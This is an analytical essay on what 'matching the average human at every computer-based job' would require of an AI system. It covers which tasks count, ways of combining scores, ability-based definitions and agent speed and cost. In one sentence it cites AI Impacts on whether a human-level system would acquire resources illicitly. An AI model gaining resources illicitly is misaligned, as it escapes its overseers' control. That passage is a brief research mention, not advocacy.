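*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study in which workers evaluated AI on tasks from their own occupations, includes a check for this problem. The researchers had a language model estimate what percentage of a listed task a written prompt covered. They told it to consider the task's physical and interpersonal parts, and whether the full task included gathering information that the prompt supplied. A prompt that covered very little of the task could score 0–10%. For example, "write a summary of these five interviews" might cover little of a task that involves finding and interviewing the five people.

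The technologist Steve Newman tried to describe what else a job involves in *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, an essay from around the start of 2025. He complained that people were predicting AI that could do everything humans do, though no one had described what that was. He listed jobs with no substantial physical component, including therapist, advice nurse, salesperson, journalist and chief executive. He then described where AI systems would struggle, drawing on a discussion with people from AI labs, universities and companies.

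One of his examples is a support specialist at a business software company. A tester could give a system 100 customer questions with the relevant documents attached, but this would not test several things the job requires. A support specialist has to learn their way around the company's internal resources, keep up as features and bugs come and go, and recognise when a problem is beyond them. They then have to decide whom to ask and exactly what to ask, so they don't waste a colleague's time.

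Longer projects require more abilities. In Newman's example of building a business, the founder has to choose an idea, divide up money and time, and decide when to persist and when to change course. They need to remember what happened months ago and learn from it. They also have to deal with people who want different things and people who are trying to cheat them.

A mathematician who commented on the essay objected to its opening joke that AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, before it could plan a weekend trip. The commenter argued that proving a major conjecture takes the same judgement, memory and ability to manage complexity. An exam question is different because its author already has a solution in mind. So the work Newman describes comes up wherever nobody has prepared the problem in advance, not only in offices.

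The discussion group expected learning and memory to be among the last barriers for AI. It was judging systems that have since been replaced, so its prediction is weak evidence about what AI lacks now. But Newman's descriptions of the work remain useful, because support specialists still have to learn about new bugs.

Anyone judging whether a system meets the definition should therefore count finding out what people want, remembering earlier work, dealing with colleagues and setting priorities over months as part of each job. If a person still does these things and passes prepared tasks to the system, the person holds the job. That person may even become more valuable, since EIG notes that better automation can raise the value of the remaining labour.

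### Calls and work directed from a distance

Voice and video calls fit the definition because they go through a computer and involve no physical handling. The argument for excluding them is that speech is a separate technology from reasoning, and a system could be an excellent tutor in writing but awkward on the phone. But an employer who hired a tutor would consider phone calls part of the job. Excluding calls would also remove most call-centre work and much sales work from the list.

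A reasonable rule for conversations that people usually have in person is to include them if some people in the job already have them by phone or video. Nestoriak and Oh found that telework tends to be more common with more complex interactive tasks and less common with those that depend on co-workers. The finding about co-workers may reflect that some conversations work less well by video, or that employers like to have teams in one room.

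Ambulance dispatchers and drone pilots direct people or machines elsewhere through a screen. Their jobs should count as computer-based even though the results are physical, because the human doesn't handle anything either. But this reasoning could bring in all physical work. If a remote-controlled robot could fix a roof, roofing would count too, and a system might fail only because nobody had built a good enough robot. To prevent this, the judge can include only jobs that people already do remotely, and give the system the same equipment and on-site colleagues as the human. Roofing would then be excluded until roofers commonly work by remote control.

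### Licences and legal responsibility

Many computer-based jobs require a licence or a person who takes legal responsibility. For instance, an auditor signs off a company's accounts, and a doctor can lose the right to practise after a serious enough mistake.

If holding a licence counts as part of the job, a system fails at any job whose licence the law reserves for humans. A change in the law could then make the same system count as AGI. It is more sensible to separate what a system can do from what it is legally allowed to do. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026) rate the tasks in the US database on three separate scales: how complex the thinking is, how hard it is to put AI to work on the task, and how far regulation restricts it. They estimate that tasks within AI's reach take up 40.2% of US labour time, judging only by the thinking involved and not by whether the law would let AI do the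 work.

An auditor who could lose her licence has a reason to look again at a suspicious invoice, and investors rely on her signature partly because they can sue if she is negligent. A system can't offer them that recourse in the same way. Someone judging whether a system meets the definition can leave out the signature and the liability but still test whether it can decide if accounts are good enough to sign. A system that approves accounts a typical auditor would reject is worse at auditing, regardless of who signs them.

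### When being human is the advantage

Newman mentions that some people would rather talk to a human therapist, or want to know that a song was sung by a human. If these preferences count, a system could fail to meet the definition no matter how good its work is.

The AI Impacts surveys avoid this problem by telling respondents to ignore aspects of a task where being human is itself an advantage. The rest of the task still counts. A juror, for example, has to weigh the evidence and be acceptable to the court, and the instruction excludes only the second requirement. AI Impacts also gives the example of a restaurant where AI can't fully compete for waiters' jobs merely because a few customers prefer human waiters. This makes little difference, so requiring AI to win over those customers sets the bar too high.

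The rule needs a limit, since someone could use it to excuse almost any failure in work with people. A system might fail to calm an angry customer because the customer dislikes machines or because the system is bad at calming people. One way to find out is a blind test, in which volunteers agree in advance to talk to either a person or a system without knowing which. If they are equally satisfied with both, the person's usual advantage came from customers knowing they were dealing with a human, and the judge can set it aside. If they still prefer the person, the system lacks a skill that the job needs.

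Therapy is a harder case than most because part of the benefit may come from believing that another person cares, and some people would say that therapy without this is no longer therapy. The rule would keep the job on the list and exclude that part from the comparison, but a judge should admit that the comparison then covers less than what the client pays for.

Shao and colleagues asked workers how much human involvement their tasks needed, and in 45.2% of occupations the most common choice was an equal partnership between human and AI. These preferences are relevant to how a company should use AI, but they don't change which tasks count as computer-based.

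### Unpaid, illegal and future work

Newman gives planning a child's summer activities as an example of a difficult task. It requires working out what the child enjoys, finding camps with places, and fitting them around the schedules of friends, family and other carers, which may mean tracking hundreds of constraints. Parents do this for free, so the definition, read literally, excludes it. That seems arbitrary, because a personal assistant might do the same planning for a wage. The judge can include an unpaid task if some people do it as part of a job; if nobody does, there are no job holders to provide a baseline. The broader forum definition of strong AGI, everything the average person can do on a computer, would include household planning whether or not anyone does it as part of a job.

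Some paid computer-based work is illegal, such as writing phishing emails or breaking into company networks for a gang. The reason to include it is that it takes ability whether or not it is legal. But testers can't easily recruit 50 professional fraudsters as a baseline, or let a system defraud people to see how well it does. Many systems will also refuse, and a refusal doesn't show whether the system could have done the work. Legal jobs such as security testing and fraud investigation use many of the same skills, so it is more practical to test those and leave illegal work off the list.

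A list of current jobs also leaves out jobs that don't exist yet. The 2009 version of the US database added 153 "new and emerging" occupations, and the 2019 version included four in cybersecurity. Nestoriak and Oh point out that a fixed list of tasks can't capture novel ones, so the task lists for existing occupations will also be partly out of date.

If "every computer-based job" included all future jobs, nobody could ever show that a system had passed. If it included only today's jobs, a system that had merely memorised them would pass and then fail next year, when a typical employee would adapt. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which introduces a test of AI on freelance projects, argues that an AI able to automate all current remote work without overfitting would probably have the general skills to take on new jobs as they arise. To check for overfitting, a judge could use a list of jobs fixed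 at a given date but include unfamiliar procedures that the system has to learn during the test, as a new employee would.

### A claims handler under both lists

O*NET OnLine's *Claims Adjusters, Examiners, and Investigators* describes the people who decide what an insurer pays after an accident, a fire or an illness. About 356,100 people in the US did this work in 2024. The entry lists 29 tasks. Only two, investigating property damage and attending mediations or trials, clearly take the worker away from the desk.

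If a list admits only occupations with no physical tasks, those two are enough to exclude all 356,100 people. Under a 60% threshold, the occupation would probably be in. But the job titles in the entry range from "Home Office Claims Specialist" to "Field Claims Adjuster", and these two people may spend their days quite differently. Suppose the specialist works entirely from files and phone calls, while the field adjuster's main purpose is to inspect damaged houses. With the main-purpose rule, a judge would treat their duties like this:

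| Duty | Desk handler, narrow list | Field adjuster, narrow list | Field adjuster, wide list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking claim forms, police reports and medical bills | In | Out | In |
| Recording payments and adjusting reserves, the money held back for a claim | In | Out | In |
| Interviewing claimants and witnesses by phone | In | Out | In |
| Negotiating a settlement by phone or email | In | Out | In |
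| Estimating damage from photographs | In | Out | In |
| Inspecting a damaged house | Not part of the job | Out | Out |
| Attending a trial in person | Out | Out | Out |
| Remembering past claims, setting priorities and asking for help | In | Out | In, for the desk work |

The wide list adds little here, because the desk handler's job already covers nearly everything the field adjuster does at a computer. It adds more for jobs such as nursing and roofing, which have no close desk-based equivalent.

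The choice about calls matters more for this job. At least ten of the 29 tasks involve dealing with other people, such as interviewing witnesses, conferring with lawyers and supervising adjusters. Everyone surveyed for the O*NET OnLine entry used both email and the phone every day. A system that handled only written claims wouldn't be doing the average handler's job, though it could do a lot of useful work. Of those surveyed, 60% also had face-to-face discussions every day. These discussions still count as computer-based if other handlers have similar ones by video.

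Authority to pay claims raises a smaller version of the licence problem. Handlers approve claims up to a limit that the insurer sets, and an insurer might refuse to let a system approve any. The judge can ignore the refusal and check whether the system would have approved the right claims and passed on the doubtful ones.

Suppose a woman whose kitchen has burned down asks to speak to a human. The AI Impacts rule lets us set aside her preference for a human, but the claims handler's other tasks still count. These include getting an accurate account from her while she is upset, explaining why the policy covers the cooker but not the fence, and noticing three weeks later that the builder's invoice includes a second bathroom.

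## What the word every demands

Even after a judge has settled the list of jobs, the verdict can depend on how the judge combines the results. Suppose the judge tests a system on five of the jobs, and the average worker in each scores 100. The system scores 180 at translation, 150 at bookkeeping, 130 at programming, 120 at copy-editing and 60 at telephone support. Read literally, the system fails the average-human definition because it scores below average at telephone support. Many people would still be tempted to call it AGI, since it easily beats the average worker at the other four jobs.

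### Four ways to combine the results

Taken literally, "every" means the system must pass each job. If it scores below 100, the average human's score, on even one job, it fails. A high score on another job, such as translation, can't make up for that.

A judge could instead require the system to pass a stated share of the jobs. This system passes four out of five, so it would meet a threshold of "most" or 75% but not 90%.

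With a weighted average, high scores on some jobs make up for low scores on others. If all five jobs have equal weight, the mean is 128. Even if the system scored 0 for telephone support, the mean would be 116. Telephone support would need about 53% of the total weight to bring the original system's average down to 100. A judge can make the average much stricter by capping each score at 100, so that extra skill at translation adds nothing. The capped mean is 92, and a system can reach 100 only by passing every job.

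The last option is to match the whole range of one average person, as *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* proposes for "strong AGI". The judge lists everything a typical person can do at a computer and requires the system to match all of it. Suppose this person could manage telephone support and some copy-editing, but none of the other three jobs. The system still fails, because its weak job is one of those two. It would have passed if its weak job had been translation, which this person can't do.

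Only the rule that a system must match the average human at each job fits the ordinary meaning of "every". The other rules may be more useful, but a judge who adopts one is using a different definition and should say so.

### How strict "every" is

Imagine a system with a 99% chance of passing each of 800 occupations, where each result is independent of the others. The chance that it passes all of them is

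0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03%. On average it would fail eight. A threshold of 95% allows 40 failures, so the same system would almost certainly meet it. The step from "95% of jobs" to "every job" is therefore much bigger than five percentage points suggest.

A shorter list makes passing every occupation much more likely. If only about 120 occupations count, which is roughly what Epoch AI's estimate of wholly remote occupations implies, the chance of passing all of them is 30%.

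But independence is a poor assumption, because jobs require many of the same abilities. A system that forgets what a client told it last week will probably do badly at bookkeeping, therapy and account management, and fixing its memory would help with all three. If the 800 occupations fell into ten groups whose members always passed or failed together, the chance of passing all 800 would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and if they formed a single group, it would be 99%.

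Assuming the same 99% chance of passing for every occupation is also unrealistic. A system might be certain to pass 799 of them but have a 20% chance at live captioning, which would make its overall chance 20%. A judge will usually learn more by looking for the hardest jobs than by counting the easy ones.

It is more reasonable to assume independence for errors in the tests themselves. If each test wrongly fails a good enough system one time in 100, a system that meets the definition will fail about eight of the 800 tests. The judge should retest the failures, though this won't catch any tests the system passed by luck.

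### Why no human would pass

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do. He later specified that they only need the potential to automate these jobs completely, partly because many current jobs will probably disappear, as buggy-whip making did.

Luke Muehlhauser considers four possible tests for AGI in *What is AGI?*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety. He ranks Nilsson's test as apparently the hardest, above holding a conversation that fools judges, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen and earning a university degree. To make it concrete, he suggests drawing up an official list of economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each. For a lorry driver, this would be the written and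 practical tests for a commercial licence.

Muehlhauser admits that this test is "a bit 'unfair'", because he doubts that any single human could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. But he thinks many unusually skilled people could pass all or nearly all of them if they spent a whole lifetime training for each job, which would take 800 lifetimes for a list of 800 jobs. He expects an AGI to train itself much faster because it would have near-perfect memory, think faster and not need sleep.

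No human would meet this definition. That is a problem if "general intelligence" means the kind of intelligence people have, since a definition that excludes every person must be measuring something else. It is much less of a problem if the aim is to find out whether a system could do the work of a whole workforce, because no single worker does that either. "Every computer-based job" fits the second aim better, but under that aim "average human" is a misleading name for the standard, which is closer to a large company staffed by average specialists.

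### Why a system that passes would be far above human level

A system that only matched the average human at every computer-based job would have a range of skills that no human has. In practice, a system that met this definition would probably be much better than the average human at most of those jobs, as AI Impacts argues.

The argument depends on AI systems being better at some jobs than others. A system meets the literal definition only when its lowest score reaches 100, and by then its other scores have usually been above 100 for some time. In the example, if the developers improve only telephone support, raising it from 60 to 100, the other scores stay at 180, 150, 130 and 120, and the mean is 136. If progress instead raises every score by the same proportion, the system meets the definition with scores of 300, 250, 217, 200 and 100. So the first system to match the average human at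 every job may be three times as good as the average human at translation, if a score of 300 means three times as good.

How far above human level the system gets at other jobs depends on how easily developers can fix its weak spots. If customer support is difficult because it requires an ability that current methods don't provide, scores on the other jobs will have plenty of time to rise. If it only needs better audio data, developers might close the gap quickly.

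GPT-6 Astra's scores show that profiles were still uneven in September 2026. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, the model scored 100% on a test of building software exploits, 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. The tests differ in difficulty, so these success rates don't show where the model is above the human average.

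AI Impacts considers a looser meaning of "human-level", in which a machine is competitive with a human overall, with some superhuman skills and some missing ones, but "competitive" is hard to define. If it means being worth as much money as a worker, a microscope might qualify as superhuman, because companies already pay more for some machines than for a person. AI Impacts therefore keeps the stricter meaning, but warns that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any system technically qualifies. For example, a system could put most translators out of work but not count as AGI because it doesn't speak to people well enough on the phone.

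### Softer thresholds

Most published definitions don't use "every". OpenAI's charter and Müller and Bostrom's survey both use "most". In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Gary Marcus recalls that OpenAI at one point suggested 80% of economically valuable work, perhaps following the investor Vinod Khosla, though Marcus isn't sure. Other definitions require 90% of knowledge work or 95% of economically valuable work. On a list of 800 jobs, an AI could fail at up to 399 under "most", 160 under 80% and 40 under 95%.

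These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what they count. The table adds invented employment figures to the example.

| Job | System's score | Workers | Weekly hours per worker | Yearly pay per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 180 | 50 | 40 | $50,000 |
| Bookkeeping | 150 | 250 | 40 | $45,000 |
| Programming | 130 | 200 | 40 | $110,000 |
| Copy-editing | 120 | 50 | 40 | $50,000 |
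| Telephone support | 60 | 450 | 24 | $24,000 |

The system passes 80% of the jobs, but only 55% of the workers hold those jobs. They account for 78% of the wages and, because many support staff work part-time, 67% of the hours. If the system had failed at programming instead of support, it would still have passed 80% of the jobs, but those jobs would have accounted for only 55% of the wages. The system's mean also changes, from 128 with equal weights to about 106 when each job is weighted by its number of workers.

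Counting jobs is the hardest choice to defend, because the result depends on how statisticians divide the labour market. Splitting "translation" into legal, medical and literary translation would give the system two more passes without changing what it can do. Counting hours better measures how much human work a system could take over. Weighting by wages fits the phrase "economically valuable" better, but it counts an hour of a programmer's time as several hours of a support worker's, which some people will find hard to accept in a definition of intelligence.

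Whichever measure the judge chooses, it has to be tied to a specific date, because jobs change. Two hundred years ago most work was farming, and machines now do nearly all of that work, but nobody considers those machines AGI. AI also affects the weights in a wage-weighted score. If cheap machine translation halves translators' pay, translation counts for less just as systems become good at it. The judge can avoid this by fixing the weights at a date before AI had much effect on the jobs.

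A high percentage can also hide a serious gap if few people do the work the system can't do. Benjamin Todd writes in *Do we already have AGI?* that AI models are still weaker than human experts at some especially important skills, such as doing novel research or leading a company. Researchers and chief executives are a small part of the workforce, so a system could fail at both jobs and still meet a 95% threshold. A judge who wants a softer rule than "every" could combine a percentage with a minimum score for each job, such as passing 95% of jobs and scoring at least 50 on the rest.

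### Scoring abilities instead of jobs

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as AGI if it matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult, without using a list of jobs. This is the most detailed attempt so far to compare a system with one person's whole range of abilities, although the person is well-educated rather than average.

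Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on which human abilities correlate. They took ten domains from the theory, each worth 10% of the total, and divided each domain's ten points among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction is worth four points, deduction and understanding other people's beliefs two each, and planning and adaptation one each.

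| Domain (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
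| Long-term memory storage | Learning new information and keeping it | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things fluently without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting, creating and reasoning about images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

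The questions are often simple for people. In one memory question, the system has to summarise the ending of a novel draft that the user shared the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues specify the tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of test questions, so anyone can grade a system by hand and use the best tests available at the time. However, two graders may reach different scores.

Hendrycks and colleagues require a system to score 100% to count as AGI. It can't earn more than ten points in any domain, so at that threshold strengths can't make up for weaknesses, and the rule is as strict as "every". But they call their standard "human-level AI, not economy-level AI" and don't offer it as a prediction of which jobs AI will automate. A system could score 100% and still be unable to do actuarial work, because the standard is a well-educated adult, who couldn't do that work without training.

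In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The zero for memory therefore describes models that have since had several successors. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) includes a forecast by Adam Khoja, who worked on the definition. He gave a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note, he wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in this forecast.

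The forecast's 95% threshold has the same problem as other averages. A system could score 95% with only half the points for memory storage, and 90% with no ability to store memories.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding up the domains for this reason. He proposes a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p:

average = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

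Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores in the n domains. With p = 1 this is the ordinary mean. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. It becomes the geometric mean at p = 0 (as a limit) and the harmonic mean at p = −1, and it approaches the lowest single score as p goes towards minus infinity. Applied to the five jobs, the formula gives these results:

| Average | Support score of 60 | Support score of 6 |
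|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 128 | 117 |
| Geometric mean | 120 | 76 |
| Harmonic mean | 111 | 26 |
| Lowest score | 60 | 6 |

The original system passes on all three means, so these averages are still less strict than "every". A weakness lowers them sharply only when its score is close to zero.

Fourati's final measure is the average result over all values of p from −1 to 1. It lowers GPT-5's score from 58% to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. His starting figure of 58% for GPT-5 is a point above the total in the table. He cites GPT-5's similarly low scores of 10% to 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as support, but two percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

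The size of his penalty is also rather arbitrary. A single zero would make the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing its zero for memory with one hundredth, still a very poor score, would raise that mean to about 39%.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the abilities equally. A zero for speed is a much smaller failure than a zero for memory storage, because a slow system can still learn and reason, while one that retains nothing can't build on experience. He suggests basing the weights partly on how closely each ability correlates with general intelligence in humans. His illustrative weights include 14% for reasoning, 6% for speed and 7% for memory storage.

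Reynolds presents these weights only as a starting point, but they make the problem he describes slightly worse. Memory storage drops from 10% of the total to 7%, and GPT-5's score rises from 57% to about 64%. A system with no long-term memory could now score 93%. This suggests that reweighting is the wrong remedy, because an ability can be essential for a job even if differences in it explain little about why some people are more intelligent than others.

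Hendrycks and colleagues had already acknowledged the basic criticism. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, and write that a system scoring 90% overall but zero for memory storage would be severely limited by a kind of amnesia. They also accept that other weights could be reasonable. They therefore publish the score for each domain alongside the total. These scores work well for diagnosing what a model lacks, but a judge who has to answer yes or no still needs a rule. Aguilera Briones makes the related point that the theory behind the ten domains comes from people with no stake in AI, but the AI researchers themselves chose the weights and the method of adding up the scores, so they need to disclose those choices.

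High scores on separate abilities also don't guarantee success at a job that combines many of them. Todd points out that the models he discussed still did worse than children at Pokémon, a video game that takes days to finish but is easier and better defined than most office jobs.

### One system or many

Suppose a second system scores 110 at telephone support and 20 at everything else, so that the two systems together cover all five jobs. Does the pair count as AGI?

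Marcus thinks that replacing every job, one at a time, with a separate specialised system would be impressive but not "general". Muehlhauser makes a similar point with his "Kludge AI", a bundle of the best narrow programs. It might be superhuman at a few tasks, but it wouldn't necessarily be able to solve unfamiliar problems or apply what it learned in one field to another.

The forum post *a bad definition of agi* argues that an AI made of parts could be generally intelligent even if each part was stupid. Its example comes from the novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which creatures called tines are only as clever as wolves on their own but become a person when four or five of them share their thoughts. Hendrycks and colleagues switch off external tools in their memory tests and regard such tools as workarounds that hide a missing ability. The post criticises this approach for assuming that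 a mind must be a single unit. It argues that written step-by-step reasoning would then be a workaround too, since it uses a model's skill with language to make up for weak logic.

The post is right that a system's internal design shouldn't matter under the average-human definition. An employer doesn't care whether one model or twenty prepared the accounts. But the definition refers to "an AI system", so the parts have to work together without a person coordinating them. If a judge tests 50 separate systems and keeps the best score for each job, the result describes the collection rather than any single system, much as the 100% human score on ARC-AGI-2 described a group of people.

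A fair rule is to fix the set of components before testing and submit every job to the whole set through the same interface, with software assigning the work to individual components. Some jobs should also require more than one specialised component. For example, a customer's phone complaint about an invoice might reveal a mistake in the accounts. The support system would have to recognise the mistake and pass it to the bookkeeping system, which would have to correct the accounts and retain the correction for the customer's next call.

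## Whether speed and cost must match

The average-human definition doesn't specify how long a system may take to do a job or how much it may cost, so a judge can read "as well as" in three ways. The quality-only reading counts only the quality of the result. The deadline reading also counts speed, but only where a job has a deadline or happens live. The productivity reading requires the system to match a worker's output both per hour and per dollar.

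### Two systems under the three readings

Suppose a person does a task in one hour for $40. System A does it equally well in six hours for $3, and system B in five minutes for $400.

If the work is a written report, both systems pass on the quality-only reading. On the deadline reading, B passes, while A passes if the report is due tomorrow but not if it is due this afternoon. Both fail on the productivity reading. A writes 13 reports for the price of one human report, but takes six times as long as a person to write each one. B writes 12 reports an hour, but each costs ten times as much as the person's.

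A can work day and night, though, which narrows the gap. It writes 28 reports in a 168-hour week, while a person working 40 hours a week writes 40. A's output is therefore a sixth of the person's per working hour but 70% of it per week, and a judge has to choose which comparison to use.

Suppose the work is an hour-long support call. A needs a minute for a reply that a human worker gives in ten seconds. A grader who sees only the transcript might pass A, but many customers would hang up. B never keeps the customer waiting, but it can't finish the call in five minutes because the customer still talks at their own pace.

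| Reading | A, report | B, report | A, call | B, call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-only | Pass | Pass | Pass, judging by the transcript | Pass |
| Deadline | Pass if the client can wait six hours | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Productivity | Fail on output per hour | Fail on cost | Fail on output per hour | Fail on cost |

The quality-only reading usefully separates ability from hardware. A faster chip would shorten A's six hours without making it any better at writing reports, and a translator who takes twice as long as her colleagues can still translate. But this reading fails for the support call, because even a good transcript poorly reflects what the customer experienced.

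The deadline reading fixes this by treating time as part of the job wherever a client would. Even accurate captions are useless to viewers of a live broadcast if they appear an hour after it. The judge then has to find out the normal turnaround for each job, which differs between employers.

The productivity reading matches the decision an employer faces. Without any limit on cost, a system could count as AGI even if nobody could afford to use it for bookkeeping. But under this reading, whether a system counts as AGI depends on local wages. If B's price fell to $30, it would pass in a country where a person costs $40 for the same work and fail in one where a person costs $10.

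People ordinarily consider two bookkeepers equally good if both do good work on time, whatever their salaries. This favours judging whether a system is AGI by whether it does the work as well as the average human and meets the deadlines, and reporting its cost separately.

### Definitions that include cost

AI Impacts distinguishes AI that can reproduce a human at any cost and speed from AI that can replace a human, meaning that it is as cheap as a human and people can use it in the same situations. An AI that can do everything a person can but costs ten billion dollars a year is human-level only in the first sense. In an earlier post, *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, AI Impacts complains that people use "human-level" for both and then confuse them.

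AI Impacts considers human-level performance at any cost relevant to how people will respond to human-level AI and to whether such a system would acquire resources illicitly. Human-level performance at human cost matters for whether AI replaces workers or makes the economy grow very fast. Someone assessing AI's effect on jobs should therefore include cost, even if the definition doesn't require it.

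Some definitions include a cost requirement. The expert surveys require machines to do the work "better and more cheaply" than humans. *A useful definition of AGI (artificial general intelligence)* (2022), a blog post, quotes a milder condition from the researcher Tom Davidson, whose AGI performs virtually any cognitive task as well as any human "for no more money" than a human would cost. A system that costs exactly as much as a human worker could meet Davidson's condition but not the surveys'.

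Neither definition mentions speed. System A meets both cost conditions at $3, and taking six hours doesn't disqualify it, even for phone work, unless being slow counts as doing the task worse.

### Running many copies

A developer can run many copies of a system at once, which raises total output without shortening any one task. If six copies of A start an hour apart, they deliver one report an hour after the first six hours, still at $3 each. Together they meet the productivity reading. But the first client still waits six hours, and six copies of A answering phones would each keep a customer waiting. Running more copies of B doesn't help, since every report still costs $400.

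The forum post *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who imagines millions of copies of an AI, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at ten times human speed would do as much in an hour as ten million people, if there were enough separate tasks, but each copy would still take an hour to write a report that takes a person ten hours.

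The number of copies could be very large. According to Epoch AI's topic page *The finances of AI*, the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run an estimated 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. A judge who counts the output of many copies should fix the number of copies before the test and include the cost of all of them.

### How long agents take

A time horizon measures how long a task takes a human, not how fast a system completes it. More direct evidence of speed comes from computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard.

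The studies from 2025 mostly counted steps. In *OSWorld-Human* (2025), Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang worked out by hand the steps needed for OSWorld, a test made up of short desktop tasks. Of the 16 agents they tested, the leading ones took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. In *UI-CUBE* (2025), agents needed 1.5 to 3.3 times as many steps as people on simple tasks, which took people 5.6 steps on average, and 1.2 to 2.1 times as many on complex tasks, which took people 41.4.

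Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) found in *cua-speedrun* that the number of steps an agent takes is only a rough guide to how long a task takes. They timed each task from when the agent received its instruction until it finished or reached a limit. With Gemini 3 Flash Preview, raising the reasoning effort from low to medium cut the average time from 492 to 268 seconds, even though the model wrote more than twice as much text. At low effort, it wasted steps on actions that kept failing, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations.

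Aggarwal and colleagues timed GPT-6 Astra on a selection of 50 OSWorld tasks. It averaged 90 seconds per task at low effort and 127 seconds at a much higher setting. People take a median of about two minutes, according to XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), so Astra seems to work at about human speed on short tasks. The comparison is loose because Aggarwal and colleagues did not time people on the 50 tasks.

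XLANG Lab's newer test, OSWorld 2.0, has much longer tasks. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim using receipts, bank records and an old report while new emails arrive. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In Aggarwal and colleagues' test, Astra at high effort averaged about 15 minutes per task, roughly a sixth of the human time. But its score of 75.0% includes partial credit, so that average includes tasks it didn't finish.

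OpenAI reports a longer time for Astra on OSWorld 2.0, roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures come from simulations on a subset of tasks that work offline, and the different setup probably explains much of the gap between Astra's two times. Both are still well below 1.6 hours.

Speed also varies widely between systems that do equally well. On the original OSWorld, the model Kimi K3 matched one of Astra's scores but took 4.4 times as long. OpenAI also offers a mode that runs Astra up to twice as fast for twice the price. A developer could quote the speed of one setting and the price of another, so a judge should take speed, cost and quality from the same run.

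### What a completed task costs

The price of an attempt is misleading when most attempts fail. A better measure is:

cost per completed task = cost per attempt ÷ share of tasks completed

XLANG Lab reports both numbers for several models from the first half of 2026. The last column below adds an invented cost for checking each attempt, ten minutes of a person's time at $40 an hour.

| Model on OSWorld 2.0 | Cost per attempt | Tasks completed | Cost per completed task | With checking |
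|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $72.40 | 20.6% | $351 | $384 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $33.60 | 18.2% | $185 | $221 |
| GPT-5.5 | $25.50 | 13.0% | $196 | $247 |
| MiniMax M3 | $2.40 | 4.6% | $52 | $197 |

At $40 an hour, a person would cost about $64 for the median task. Only MiniMax M3 is cheaper, and it no longer is once the cost of having someone check about 22 attempts to find each success is included. The comparison also favors the agents because they mostly completed the shorter tasks. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 completed 20–24% of tasks that take people under 45 minutes and none that take over 163 minutes.

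Astra is newer and probably cheaper than the person per completed task. Aggarwal and colleagues put its cost at $7.39 per attempt at high effort. With the same ten-minute check, it would be cheaper if it completed at least 22% of the tasks. It probably does, given that Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% with a partial score of only 54.8%, though somebody would still have to do the tasks Astra failed.

Ten minutes may not be enough to check a model's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models real tasks from their own work at Epoch AI. They would have rejected or revised every output from the best models if a colleague had submitted it, even though those outputs met 65% of the requirements on average. An employer has to pay for the corrections as well as the model.

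A fair cost comparison should include failed attempts by people as well as AI. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's attempt to price human work on a contest to train a small language model faster. Making the training one per cent faster took about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour, and most of that time went into ideas that didn't work. METR calls the figure very uncertain.

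### Whether agents are getting cheaper

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), suspected that AI agents were completing longer tasks partly because developers were spending much more on each task. To test this, he used a METR chart to calculate an "hourly" cost for each agent, which is the cost of a task at the agent's 50% time horizon divided by the hours a person would need for it.

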